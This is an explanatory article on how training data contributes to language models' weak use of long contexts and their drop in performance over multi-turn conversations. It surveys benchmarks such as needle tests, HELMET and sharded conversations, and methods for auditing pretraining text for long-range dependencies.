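# How training data weakens language models over long contexts and many turns, and how to correct it

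## How a chat model is trained, and the two weaknesses in question

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chat assistants are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests and hold conversations. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Context windows have grown quickly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces their growth from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to 1 million and 10 million, enough to hold *War and Peace* many times over.

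Two weaknesses have persisted despite that growth. Language models make poor use of material far back in a long input. They also do worse on a task when the user gives the same information over several messages instead of in one. One explanation for both is the training data, specifically what text a model is trained on and what the training rewards.

### What each training stage rewards

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. Developers cut an enormous body of text into sequences of fixed length, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it in the same sequence. For a sequence of T tokens, training tries to lower the quantity

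loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the model's average surprise at the token that really came next. Every token carries the same weight in this average, whether the word just before gives it away or only a remark 5,000 tokens back would. Text before the start of the sequence cannot help at all, so training never rewards a model for using it. Liu and colleagues put the usual limit of standard pretraining data at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens.

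*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, including the data. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. A "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens in sequences of the same length, with more mathematics, code and question answering and some instruction examples.

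Continued pretraining, which some papers call mid-training or context extension, keeps the same loss but uses longer sequences. For Olmo 3, this stage took 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter model, less than 2% of the pretraining total in each case. It extended the context window to about 65,000 tokens. Other developers use more tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pretraining on 8,000-token sequences, then training on about 1.9 trillion tokens at sequence lengths of 32,000, 128,000 and 512,000, mostly at 32,000. Long documents are a minority of the data even in this stage. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) gives 25–30% as the typical share of long data. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), most of the tokens come from the ordinary mixture, and the rest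 come from long documents and synthetic tasks that require information from distant parts of the text.

Post-training then turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example requests paired with good replies. The loss is again the next-token loss, usually taken over the reply alone, so the model learns to produce replies like those in the examples. Preference tuning uses two replies to the same request, with a label for the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a program that checks a sum or runs code, or from another model acting as judge.

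The Olmo 3 models that reason before answering went through SFT, then DPO, then RL on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. The order can vary. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran RL first, in five separate domains, then merged the resulting models and finished with a round of SFT aimed at the remaining gaps.

The structure of the training examples matters more to these weaknesses than the order of the training stages. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A one-turn example can teach a model to answer an opening message, but it contains no later replies for training to reward. RL on single replies has a similar limitation, since a clarifying question contains no answer for the checking program to mark correct and so receives no reward.

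### Long text and long-range dependencies

A long-range dependency is a place in a text where predicting the next token correctly requires information from thousands of tokens earlier. A long text may have none. For example, a file of 300 recipes, each 100 tokens long, runs to 30,000 tokens, but a model could predict the last recipe just as well without the first 299. If a line in the first recipe defined "the house spice mix" as cumin, clove and sumac, and the last recipe called for the house spice mix and then named the three spices, the file would be hardly longer, but it would have a dependency spanning nearly its whole length.

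The text also has only one passage that depends on the earlier definition. If the names of the spices take five tokens, and seeing the definition lowers the loss on each by 5 units, the average loss over 30,000 tokens falls by 25/30,000, or less than a thousandth of a unit. A model that ignored everything but the last 2,000 tokens would have almost the same average loss.

In real text, too, most words seem to be predictable from the text just before them. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage whose next word is "neighbour". Given a short stretch of the preceding text, the model fails to predict the word. Given a longer stretch, it predicts "friend", which makes sense but is wrong, and it predicts "neighbour" only when the stretch is longer still. The paper also measures how much preceding text three open models needed across government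 reports, meeting transcripts, book chapters and shorter documents. In sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75–80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. This figure probably overstates somewhat how often a short context is enough, because it covers only places where the model, given the full text, was both right and confident. It excludes words that need distant information and that the model still gets wrong.

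Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long Context is Not Long at All* that some long training samples are short documents picked at random and joined end to end, so the later documents don't depend on the earlier ones. Even in a novel, they argue, most tokens depend only on a brief span before them. Collecting long documents therefore doesn't guarantee that the training data contains long-range dependencies.

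### Poor use of distant material

A model can accept a long input without making much use of it. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "weak extrapolation", where next-token prediction stays as good as the input grows, from "strong extrapolation", where performance on real long-input tasks holds up too. The recipe file suggests why weak extrapolation is easier to achieve. If nearby words determine most predictions, the average loss can stay low even when the model makes almost no use of distant text.

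Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on long documents with a context window of 32,768 tokens, then asked it to look up the value for a given key in a list of key-value pairs. It succeeded 77.4% of the time with 140 pairs (about 8,000 tokens) and 59.5% of the time with 300 pairs (about 16,000 tokens). The task requires no reasoning, and the longer list filled only half the window.

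### Worse performance over several turns

Although a conversation gets longer with every turn, the multi-turn weakness is distinct from the long-context one and can appear even in a short conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) uses a school problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. The paper then splits the problem into five short messages, a test it calls a sharded conversation. The first message asks how long he will need, and the others supply the snowball fight with his sister, the rate, the target and the melting. Until the last message arrives, the request is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information needed to answer it correctly. A model that answers one message too early, before the melting is mentioned, gets 3 hours and must then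 correct its answer.

The five messages total about forty words. With the model's replies, the conversation takes up hundreds of tokens in a window that may hold a hundred thousand or more, so nothing in it is far away. Yet on school problems of this kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.2 out of 100 when given the whole problem in one message and 64.3 when given the pieces one at a time. It scored 89.3 when the same pieces were put in a single message as a bulleted list, which rules out the rewording as the cause. The average loss across fifteen models and six tasks was 39%. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, splitting a request into just two messages was enough to hurt performance.

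More recent models still have the weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same comparison on five models and found a loss in all of them. On a scale from 0 to 1 it came to 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, against 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. The task that held up best overall was summarising a collection of documents, which is the only one of the six with a long input. If length were driving the loss, summarising should have suffered most. (Scores on it are low to begin with, 31.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the earlier study, so it also has less far to fall.)

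Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct control with programming tasks in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*. They turned single coding requests into three-message tasks averaging around 400 tokens. To test whether length alone lowered scores, they replaced the first two messages with requests from unrelated tasks, which made the input longer than the genuine three-message version. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 56.8% on the single request and 58% after the unrelated messages, but 38.7% when the three messages built on one another. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, lost about 6 points with the unrelated messages and 12 when the messages built up a program step by step, so for weaker models the extra text may account for part of the drop.

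Another possible cause is the model's own earlier replies. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of factual answers in dialogue, reports that the length of the dialogue cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy, and that models given a clean, accurate history did better than models asked only the final question. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that deleting the model's past replies from multi-turn mathematics problems restores part of the lost performance. But deletion also shortens the input, so the cause remains unclear.

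Li and colleagues closed that gap by replacing each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original's length. On 264 conversations, the short version raised scores by 0.069 and the padded version by 0.068. The content of the old replies therefore did harm, while their length made no visible difference. But over all 2,973 conversations, the short version raised scores by just 0.027, a small fraction of the typical loss. On coding tasks, the short version made results worse, presumably because the model had been building on its own earlier code.

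The weakness can also appear when no information is missing. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) ended each conversation with a complete request that needed nothing from the earlier turns, and kept conversations below about 4,700 tokens to exclude long-context effects. A judge model compared each reply with the one the tested model gave when it received the same request on its own. A score of 50% would mean no difference, and a lower score means the reply in the conversation tended to be worse. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%, but the small Qwen 3 8B scored 53.2%, so the effect is neither universal nor always large.

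The two weaknesses occur together in long conversations. *FronTalk* (2026) tests models on building web pages through dialogue, where the context can pass 100,000 tokens. Cutting the context limit from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 42.0 to 47.8, which closed only about a sixth of the gap to its single-turn score of 76.1.

### The data explanation as two claims

Since the weaknesses differ, the data explanation needs a separate claim for each.

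The claim about pretraining is that predicting pretraining text rarely requires distant information, so next-token training gives a model little practice in retrieving it. The measurements by Vakilian and colleagues suggest this, as does the 8,000-token sequence length. Long documents may be more common than expected. Ettinger and colleagues converted academic PDFs to plain text and gathered 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens, including 4.5 million of more than 32,000. But these counts don't show how many of the documents contain similarly long dependencies.

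The post-training claim is that SFT, preference tuning and RL mostly use short, single-turn, complete examples, so a model learns to give a full answer at once and gets no practice in waiting, asking or revising. Graf and colleagues describe open training recipes as primarily single-turn, and say that any multi-turn data is added without systematic study of its effect. The claim would fit the behaviour that Laban and Hayashi observed, in which models proposed full solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those answers after new information had made them out of date. But the evidence about recipes comes from developers who publish their data, whereas many of the models that fail these tests are closed, and the details of GPT-5's post-training, for example, are not public.

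Each claim also combines a fact about text with the idea that this fact causes a weakness. Counting can establish the fact, but testing the cause requires an experiment in which researchers change the data, hold the model and the amount of training fixed, and see whether the weakness shrinks. Counting can't rule out two other explanations. The weakness may come from the model's architecture (in Olmo 3, for instance, three out of four layers can attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens), or from users whose requests are too vague for any model to answer well.

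## Measuring the weaknesses before changing the data

An experiment on training data needs a test whose score would change if the data were at fault. Some widely used tests are so easy that almost every recent model passes them. Others give low scores that could be due to the length of the input, the wording of the request or the number of turns. A useful test runs the same model on the same task and changes only one of these factors.

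### Needle tests and what they miss

The best-known test of long inputs is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. For example, the tester might put the sentence "The gate code is 4471" two thirds of the way through a 100,000-token history of canals, then ask for the gate code. The tester repeats the test with different needle depths and text lengths, and reports how often the model finds the needle.

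The test is easy to run and mark, and a failure is informative because a model that can't find the gate code is unlikely to do anything harder with distant text. A pass is much less informative because the question uses the same words as the needle and nothing else in the text resembles the needle. The model only has to match one passage and copy from it, without comparing passages or identifying where one corrects another.

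In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) found a large gap between passing this test and using a long input well. They reproduced Fu and colleagues' earlier recipe for extending the context window on Llama 3 8B. Fu and colleagues had relied during development on needle tests and perplexity, a measure of next-token loss that can keep improving while performance on long tasks gets worse. The reproduced model scored 100 on the needle test and 95.8 on looking up values in a long list of random keys. But it scored 52.1 on answering questions from retrieved Wikipedia articles and only 23.1 on re-ranking, in which the model receives a shuffled list of documents and must put the ten most relevant to a query in order. Re-ranking requires the model to judge every document and then compare those judgements.

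Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.0 on re-ranking, and Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly nine times as large, scored 49.2. Both also scored 100 on the needle test, so that test can't distinguish between them. A developer who tracked only the needle score would have had no reason to keep working on any of the three models.

Even so, part of the low score of 23.1 may come from poor judgement of relevance rather than the long-input weakness, since re-ranking is hard for the 70B model too. Poor judgement would lower the score just as much with a dozen documents. Separating the two requires running the same task at several lengths, as in the key-value test by Chen and colleagues.

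The harder tasks come from HELMET, a collection of long-input tests. Gao and colleagues used six kinds of HELMET task during development: key-value lookup, questions on retrieved articles, re-ranking, learning to classify from many labelled examples in the input, questions about a whole book, and summaries of long legal documents. They kept the remaining HELMET tasks for the finished model, because repeatedly choosing changes that raise six scores can produce a model that improves on little else. They also reported results on two other long-input benchmarks, RULER (which is synthetic, like the needle test) and ∞Bench. Li and colleagues (September 2026) cite LongMemEval and LoCoMo for information scattered over long interactions.

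### Testing after fine-tuning

After continued pretraining, a model only continues text. If a tester gives it a contract and asks for a summary, it may write more of the contract. Gao and colleagues therefore put every experimental model through SFT before testing its long-input abilities, even when the experiment was about pretraining data.

They checked that testing after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made a difference. They trained Llama 3 8B on up to 5 billion tokens of a mixture rich in long documents, saved copies along the way, and tested each copy before and after SFT on UltraChat, a public set of chat conversations. Scores on re-ranking and on questions about retrieved articles kept rising with more long-document training when measured after SFT, but the improvement was unclear or absent when measured before it. Before SFT, the model failed completely at answering questions about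 books and summarizing legal documents, so these tasks could only be tested afterward. SFT didn't make the scores much noisier across two training runs.

Testing only before SFT can also lead to the wrong choice of data. On key-value lookup and retrieved articles, training on a high proportion of long documents gave the best results before SFT but seriously hurt performance after it. The suggested explanation is that a model trained only on long text is a poor starting point for ordinary SFT.

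A developer also has to check that the model hasn't got worse at short tasks, which a long-input score alone would not show. Gao and colleagues tracked five short tasks, this time before SFT so they could compare directly with the original model. After training on the older long-document mixture, Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 44.7 to 40.6. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell from 66.5 to 63.1.

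### Splitting one request over several turns

Multi-turn benchmarks have a similar problem with easy tests. In many of them, each turn sets a small task that could be graded separately. Laban and Hayashi call such conversations episodic and argue that they overstate a model's ability because the model never has to assemble a request from pieces. The multi-turn tasks also tend to differ from the single-turn ones, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much the extra turns hurt performance. Laban and Hayashi's sharded simulation avoids both problems by splitting requests from existing single-turn benchmarks into pieces.

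For the snowball problem, a language model divided the original paragraph into segments and rewrote each one as a message that a person might type. The first message is the question, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The other four had to make sense in any order. The researchers then ran the original, the list of messages and a shuffled list ten times each, and dropped any request for which either list scored below 80% of the original's score. Two of them reviewed every remaining request by hand.

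The three main conditions present the same facts in different ways. FULL is the original paragraph. CONCAT puts all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. SHARDED starts with the question alone and reveals at most one more piece per turn.

In SHARDED, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It has all the pieces, reads the conversation so far and chooses the piece that fits best, so if the model being tested asks how fast Jay works, the next message can give the rate. Nobody tells the model that more information is coming. A classifier sorts each of its replies into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer. When the model attempts an answer, the system extracts and grades it. The conversation ends once an answer is right or the pieces run out.

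Each conversation receives the score of its best attempt. On the snowball problem, the model gets up to five attempts in SHARDED and one in FULL, so the scoring favors the multi-turn condition. Simulator errors also seem too rare to explain the results. The researchers inspected a sample of conversations and found errors that disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of them.

They tested 15 models from eight families, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The roughly 600 requests came from six tasks: Python functions, database queries, function calls (commands that make another program do something, such as play a song), school maths, table captions and summaries with citations. They ran each request ten times for each model and condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

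The average loss of 39% is the drop from FULL to SHARDED. CONCAT scores were 95.1% of FULL, so the rewording explains little of that drop. The 80% filter helped keep the CONCAT scores high by removing the requests whose scores fell most when reworded, but it can't explain the drop in SHARDED, which used the same remaining requests. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%, so reasoning for longer before each reply didn't prevent the drop.

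Having several turns isn't enough to cause the loss. In the first version of the paper, Laban and Hayashi also split up a translation task, giving the model two more German sentences at each turn until it had ten. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse than with the whole document. New sentences leave the earlier translation as it was, whereas the message about melting snowballs changes the answer. (Revision may not be the only difficulty, since Graf and colleagues' TurnWise test found a loss for some models even when the last request was complete.)

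Models also scored higher when they made their first attempt later in the conversation. On code and maths, conversations averaged 30.9 when the first attempt came in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it came in the final fifth. This fits the idea that models are too quick to answer, but nobody made the models wait, and the requests on which they did wait may have differed in other ways. Answers also grew longer as the conversation went on. Correct programs from SHARDED were 27% longer than correct programs from FULL, which suggests that the models kept leftover code from earlier attempts.

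The models' citations in the summary task showed a pattern similar to the long-input weakness. After eight turns, 20% of citations were to documents from the last turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% were to documents from the second turn and 8% to documents from the third.

### Aptitude and unreliability

An average loss of 39% could mean that the models had become unable to do some of the tasks. It could also mean that they still did them on a good run and failed on a bad one. To tell these apart, Laban and Hayashi took the N scores from repeated runs of one request, S₁ to S_N, each between 0 and 100, and calculated three numbers:

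average performance: P = (1/N) · Σᵢ Sᵢ

aptitude: A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability: U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly the score on a good run, and unreliability is the difference in score between a good run and a bad one. Both were calculated for each request and then averaged over all requests.

Suppose an erratic model scores 100 six times and 0 four times, for an average of 60. Its 90th percentile is 100 and its 10th is 0, so A = 100 and U = 100 − 0 = 100. A steady model that scores 60 all ten times has the same average, but both percentiles are 60, so A = 60 and U = 0. Trying again is worthwhile only with the erratic model. Training should make that model more consistent at what it can already do, but teach the steady model to do the task better.

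The measure is coarse when answers are scored only as right or wrong. With ten runs, two successes and eight successes both give A = 100 and U = 100, so a model could go from usually solving a request to usually failing it without either number changing. Detecting that drop still requires the average.

From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to about 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aptitude fell from 83 to 71 and its unreliability rose from 13 to 50. In FULL, the stronger models were also more reliable, with an unreliability of 14 for GPT-4.1 and 49 for Llama 3.1 8B. That advantage disappeared in SHARDED, where all fifteen models had an unreliability between 44 and 63.

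Most of the damage therefore seems to come from erratic failures. But the definitions probably understate the loss of aptitude. On a right-or-wrong task, two successes in ten runs are enough for a perfect aptitude score, and each SHARDED run already counts the best of several attempts.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token, doesn't solve the problem. With GPT-4o's temperature at 0, its unreliability was 2.8 in FULL but 29.7 in SHARDED, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. Models' output still varies slightly at temperature 0, and one different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

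### Restating the earlier messages

If the models can still do the tasks, putting the scattered information back together should help. Laban and Hayashi tried two ways of doing this. RECAP runs an ordinary SHARDED conversation and adds a final message that lists all the pieces. SNOWBALL (the name has nothing to do with the maths problem) repeats every earlier piece in each new message. They tested both on code, database queries, maths and function calls, with these average scores:

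| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

RECAP recovered about 52% of the gap between SHARDED and FULL for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-4o-mini. SNOWBALL recovered about 18% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini figure is somewhat higher than the 15–20% stated in the paper's text.

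The last message in RECAP is much like the CONCAT message, except that it follows a failed conversation. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when given the list of requirements alone and 76.6 when the list came at the end of a conversation. The model evidently still has much of its ability, since once the requirements are in one place, it solves many of the tasks it had failed. The 14-point gap suggests that the earlier conversation still hurts performance even after the user has repeated everything.

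RECAP probably overstates how much a real product could recover, because the final message tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong and the model gets one more attempt. A real chat system also doesn't know which message will be the last. SNOWBALL doesn't depend on this information, so its smaller gains are a better guide to what repetition can do in practice.

Warning the model helped even less. When the researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions to tell it that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Its code score rose by almost 7 points, but its function-call score fell by 6.

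These results give some reason to think that new training data could repair the weakness. The models can still do the tasks, so the new examples may not need to teach programming or arithmetic, only what to do while a request is incomplete and how to revise an answer afterwards. But the results don't show that missing training examples caused the problem. An architecture that had trouble combining scattered information could produce the same pattern.

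### Replacing the model's earlier replies

In September 2026, Li and colleagues compared five models on 627 requests from the same six tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the losses ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, with DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.211. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and marked only the final answer, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 39% and don't measure unreliability. The two newest models, Luna and Grok 4.5, lost the least, but five models are too few to establish a trend. Skill on complete requests didn't predict the size of the loss either, since Grok 4.5 had the highest score on them (FULL) but not the smallest loss.

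They also replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write its final reply again, a test that is relevant to the harm that remains after RECAP. Scores rose by 0.027 on average, but they rose by 0.223 on function calls and fell by 0.133 on code, where the model builds on its earlier work. Function calls may have improved because they are short and the model can write them afresh from the user's messages, so an earlier wrong version only gets in the way. DeepSeek V3.2's average score fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved.

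On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model may give a different answer when it tries again. To check this, the researchers took 40 selected Qwen3-14B conversations and also had the model rewrite the last reply with its history unchanged. Replacing the history scored 0.358 higher than rewriting alone, so the old replies were lowering the score, at least in those conversations.

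They then replaced one reply at a time and let the model regenerate everything after it. Among 237 conversations that had gone badly, 63.7% contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements may have been due to chance, because each conversation offered about six replies to try. When the researchers reran 60 of the replacements with the strongest effects twice more, the effect had the same direction in all three runs in only 43 cases. Overall, replacing a reply helped in about 32% of positions, hurt in 11% and changed nothing in the rest. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference.

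No simple rule, such as deleting the oldest replies, would therefore separate the harmful replies from the useful ones. A similar problem arises in training, because a model that learned to ignore its own replies would probably do better on function calls and worse on code.

### Conversations about code and about retrieved documents

Two other studies from 2026 found faults that the original sharding test would miss or misdescribe.

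In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. They gave six models 542 small Python tasks, each followed by seven further requests, such as checking for invalid input, accepting numbers as text or turning the function into a class. Each request stated in full what it wanted, unlike the opening message of a sharded conversation. The researchers reran the original tests after every turn. By the end, the code for 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, passed fewer of those tests than at the start. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 76.1% to 31.6%.

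Four of the researchers labelled 384 failures and attributed 55.7% to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, but only 21.1% to the model forgetting earlier context. In a typical conflict, a new check for invalid input rejected something that the original task allowed. Repeating the earlier requirements before each turn therefore helped little, raising Llama's final pass rate from 31.6% to 35.8%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 75.8% to 80.1%, but it had also started 3.6 points higher by chance in that run, so most of the gain did not come from the reminders. It worked much better to rerun the tests after each turn and give the model one retry from its last working version when the pass rate dropped, which brought the final pass rates to 47.3% for Llama and 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3. However, this method relies on the same tests that produce the final score, which an ordinary user may not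 have.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied sharding to systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. They tested ten models and seven search methods on 750 questions that each require several facts. When the search query contained all the user's messages so far, scores fell by 11.7% on average from FULL to SHARDED.

The average score fell by 5.1 points on a 100-point scale that measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer. By the study's figures, rewording the question as a list (CONCAT) lowered the score by about 5.8 points, and spreading the list over several turns raised it by about 0.6, because each turn triggered a new search. With BM25, which matches keywords, rewording alone lowered the score by 11.7 points. Much of the loss therefore came from worse search queries, which training the language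 model on more conversations would not obviously fix.

The language model was also part of the problem. Handa and Azad picked out pairs of conversations in which both the FULL and the SHARDED version had retrieved every document needed, and SHARDED still scored 11.6 points lower. They also found that restating the user's messages recovered nearly all of the loss with the three search methods that first extract names or keywords from the query, but less than half with the other four.

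Their results also show that an average can hide unreliability. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points on average, but its unreliability almost doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0. Across all ten models, unreliability rose by 47% while aptitude fell by just 1.9 points. Without any search, however, aptitude fell by 4 points and unreliability stayed the same. Erratic failure is therefore common in multi-turn tests, but not universal.

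The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, so the studies did not measure how large the loss is in models released since September 2026.

### Which result points to which fault

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Low needle score | The model can't find a distant fact |
| High needle score, but re-ranking gets worse as the input grows | The model can copy a distant fact but can't weigh many passages together |
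| CONCAT well below FULL | Rewording hurts the model or its search query, or the pieces have lost information |
| CONCAT close to FULL, SHARDED far below | The model handles information badly when it arrives over several turns |
| Steady aptitude, higher unreliability | The model can do the task but often goes wrong along the way |
| Lower aptitude, steady unreliability | The model does worse even on its good runs |
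| RECAP recovers much of the loss | The model didn't put the scattered requirements together by itself |
| Neutral replies in place of its own raise the score | The model relies too much on its earlier answers |
| Old tests fail after a new, complete request | The model's new work conflicts with earlier requirements |

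## Auditing pretraining text for long-range dependencies

The claim about pretraining assumes that few predictions in ordinary text depend on distant text, so testing it requires measuring the text as well as the models. The simplest audit counts long documents. Two more detailed audits use a language model, one to estimate how much preceding text a prediction needs and the other to estimate how much distant text improves it.

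### How much long text there is

Gao and colleagues counted the tokens in documents of at least 64K (65,536) tokens. Most of their sources are part of SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens. For code, they also took software repositories from another collection and joined all the files in each one into a single document.

| Source | Tokens in documents of at least 64K tokens |
|---|---|
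| Code repositories, files joined | 98.8 billion |
| Books | 33.2 billion |
| Web crawl | 15.3 billion |
| Scientific papers | 5.2 billion |
| Single code files | 2.8 billion |
| Wikipedia | 0.1 billion |

SlimPajama's long documents hold about 57 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of the collection, and more than half of those tokens are in books. The largest figure in the table depends on what counts as a document. Few code files are long by themselves, and the count doesn't show whether the files in a repository depend on one another.

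Long documents also tend to come from different sources than short ones. *M+*, a 2025 paper on long-term memory for language models, reports that SlimPajama has 11.2 million documents of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but only 193,000 of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Books make up 0.02% of the shorter group and 41% of the longer one. An experiment that compares training on long and short documents may therefore also be comparing books with web pages.

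How scarce long text looks depends partly on where developers search for it. Ettinger and colleagues assembled a pool of over 600 billion tokens for Olmo 3, nearly all of it from academic PDFs. The pool includes documents as short as 8,000 tokens, so its size isn't directly comparable with the count above. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a paper on the formatting of pretraining text, notes that the pool has no category for books, transcripts or other long prose.

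Most pretraining uses sequences too short to hold these documents whole. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, a 90,000-token book is split into eleven separate pieces. According to the same paper, Llama 3 was trained on roughly 16.4 trillion tokens, 15.6 trillion of them in sequences of that length. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in sequences half as long, and only about 126 billion more to extend its context. The supply of long documents therefore matters mainly for continued pretraining, and even there it may not predict how well a model handles long contexts. The developers of SmolLM3, a small open model, found that adding more repositories, books and long web pages brought no further gain on the long-context benchmarks RULER and HELMET.

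### Minimal context length

A more direct audit looks at single predictions. Vakilian and colleagues define the minimal context length of a token as the smallest number of preceding tokens from which a model predicts it correctly and confidently:

MCL(s | t) = smallest ℓ such that top(last ℓ tokens of s) = t and p₁ − p₂ ≥ 0.2

Here s is the text so far, t is the actual next token, and "top" is the token to which the model assigns the highest probability. The two highest token probabilities are p₁ and p₂, so the second condition rules out near ties.

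Suppose a government report reads "the Committee on Ways and" and the next word is "Means". A model can predict "Means" from the words just before it. Elsewhere in the report, the next word might be the surname of a witness last named 900 tokens earlier. The model may not rank that surname first unless its context includes the earlier mention.

The researchers took 100 documents from each of six collections. They kept the first 1,000 tokens of the stories, news articles and Wikipedia pages, and chose government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. In each document, they sampled 100 positions where the model predicted the next token correctly and confidently from the full text. At each position they hid everything except the last 32 tokens, then widened the visible part until the model succeeded again. In the long documents, each step added 64 tokens. They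 masked the hidden text instead of deleting it, so the remaining tokens kept their original position numbers.

The finding that 75–80% of predictions needed at most 96 tokens therefore means that most predictions in the long documents succeeded at the first or second window size. The share of predictions that needed a given context length fell roughly as a power of that length. For short documents the exponent was between 2 and 2.5, so doubling the length cut the share to about a quarter or less. For long documents it was between 1.5 and 2, so somewhat more predictions needed distant text.

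The measure leaves out words that the model got wrong even with the full text, and these may be the most important ones for explaining the weakness. The texts also stop near 7,000 tokens, so the measure can't detect a dependency between a novel's opening and closing chapters.

Predicting the right next token is also a lenient standard. The researchers tried a stricter one, measuring how much text the model needs before its probabilities for all possible next tokens come close to those it gives with the full text. Short contexts still dominated, but less strongly. Requiring a closer match made the amount of text needed vary more, and more predictions needed nearly the whole text. Distant text may often adjust a model's probabilities without changing which token is most likely.

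### Key tokens

The third audit measures how much distant text helps. It comes from *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A model reads each token xᵢ twice, once after all the preceding text lᵢ and once after only the nearest part of it, sᵢ:

gain(xᵢ) = log p(xᵢ | lᵢ) − log p(xᵢ | sᵢ)

With the default settings, sᵢ is about 4,096 tokens long, and xᵢ is a key token if

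gain(xᵢ) > 2 and log p(xᵢ | lᵢ) > −2

The logarithms are natural, so the first condition means that the distant text makes the token more than 7.4 times as probable. The second means that the token's probability with the full text is above 13.5%, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even then.

In the recipe file from the first section, suppose that including the distant definition of the house spice mix in the context raises the probability of "cumin" from 2% to 90%. The gain is log(0.90/0.02) ≈ 3.8, so "cumin" is a key token. The "and" before the last spice is not a key token if its probability rises only from 90% to 95%, a gain of about 0.05.

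Fang and colleagues tested the definition on a task in which the model must report the number stored in one line of a long list. In the answer sentence, only the digits depend on distant text, so they knew the correct label for each token in advance. The two conditions together classified 98.2% of these tokens correctly, compared with 85.6% for the first condition alone.

They then calculated perplexity over key tokens only, a measure they call LongPPL:

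LongPPL = exp(−average of log p(xᵢ | lᵢ) over the key tokens)

Across nine models, LongPPL on government reports had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-input tasks, so models with lower LongPPL tended to score higher. Ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with those scores. Nine models is a small sample, but the contrast supports the idea that a few tokens provide most of the information about long-context ability.

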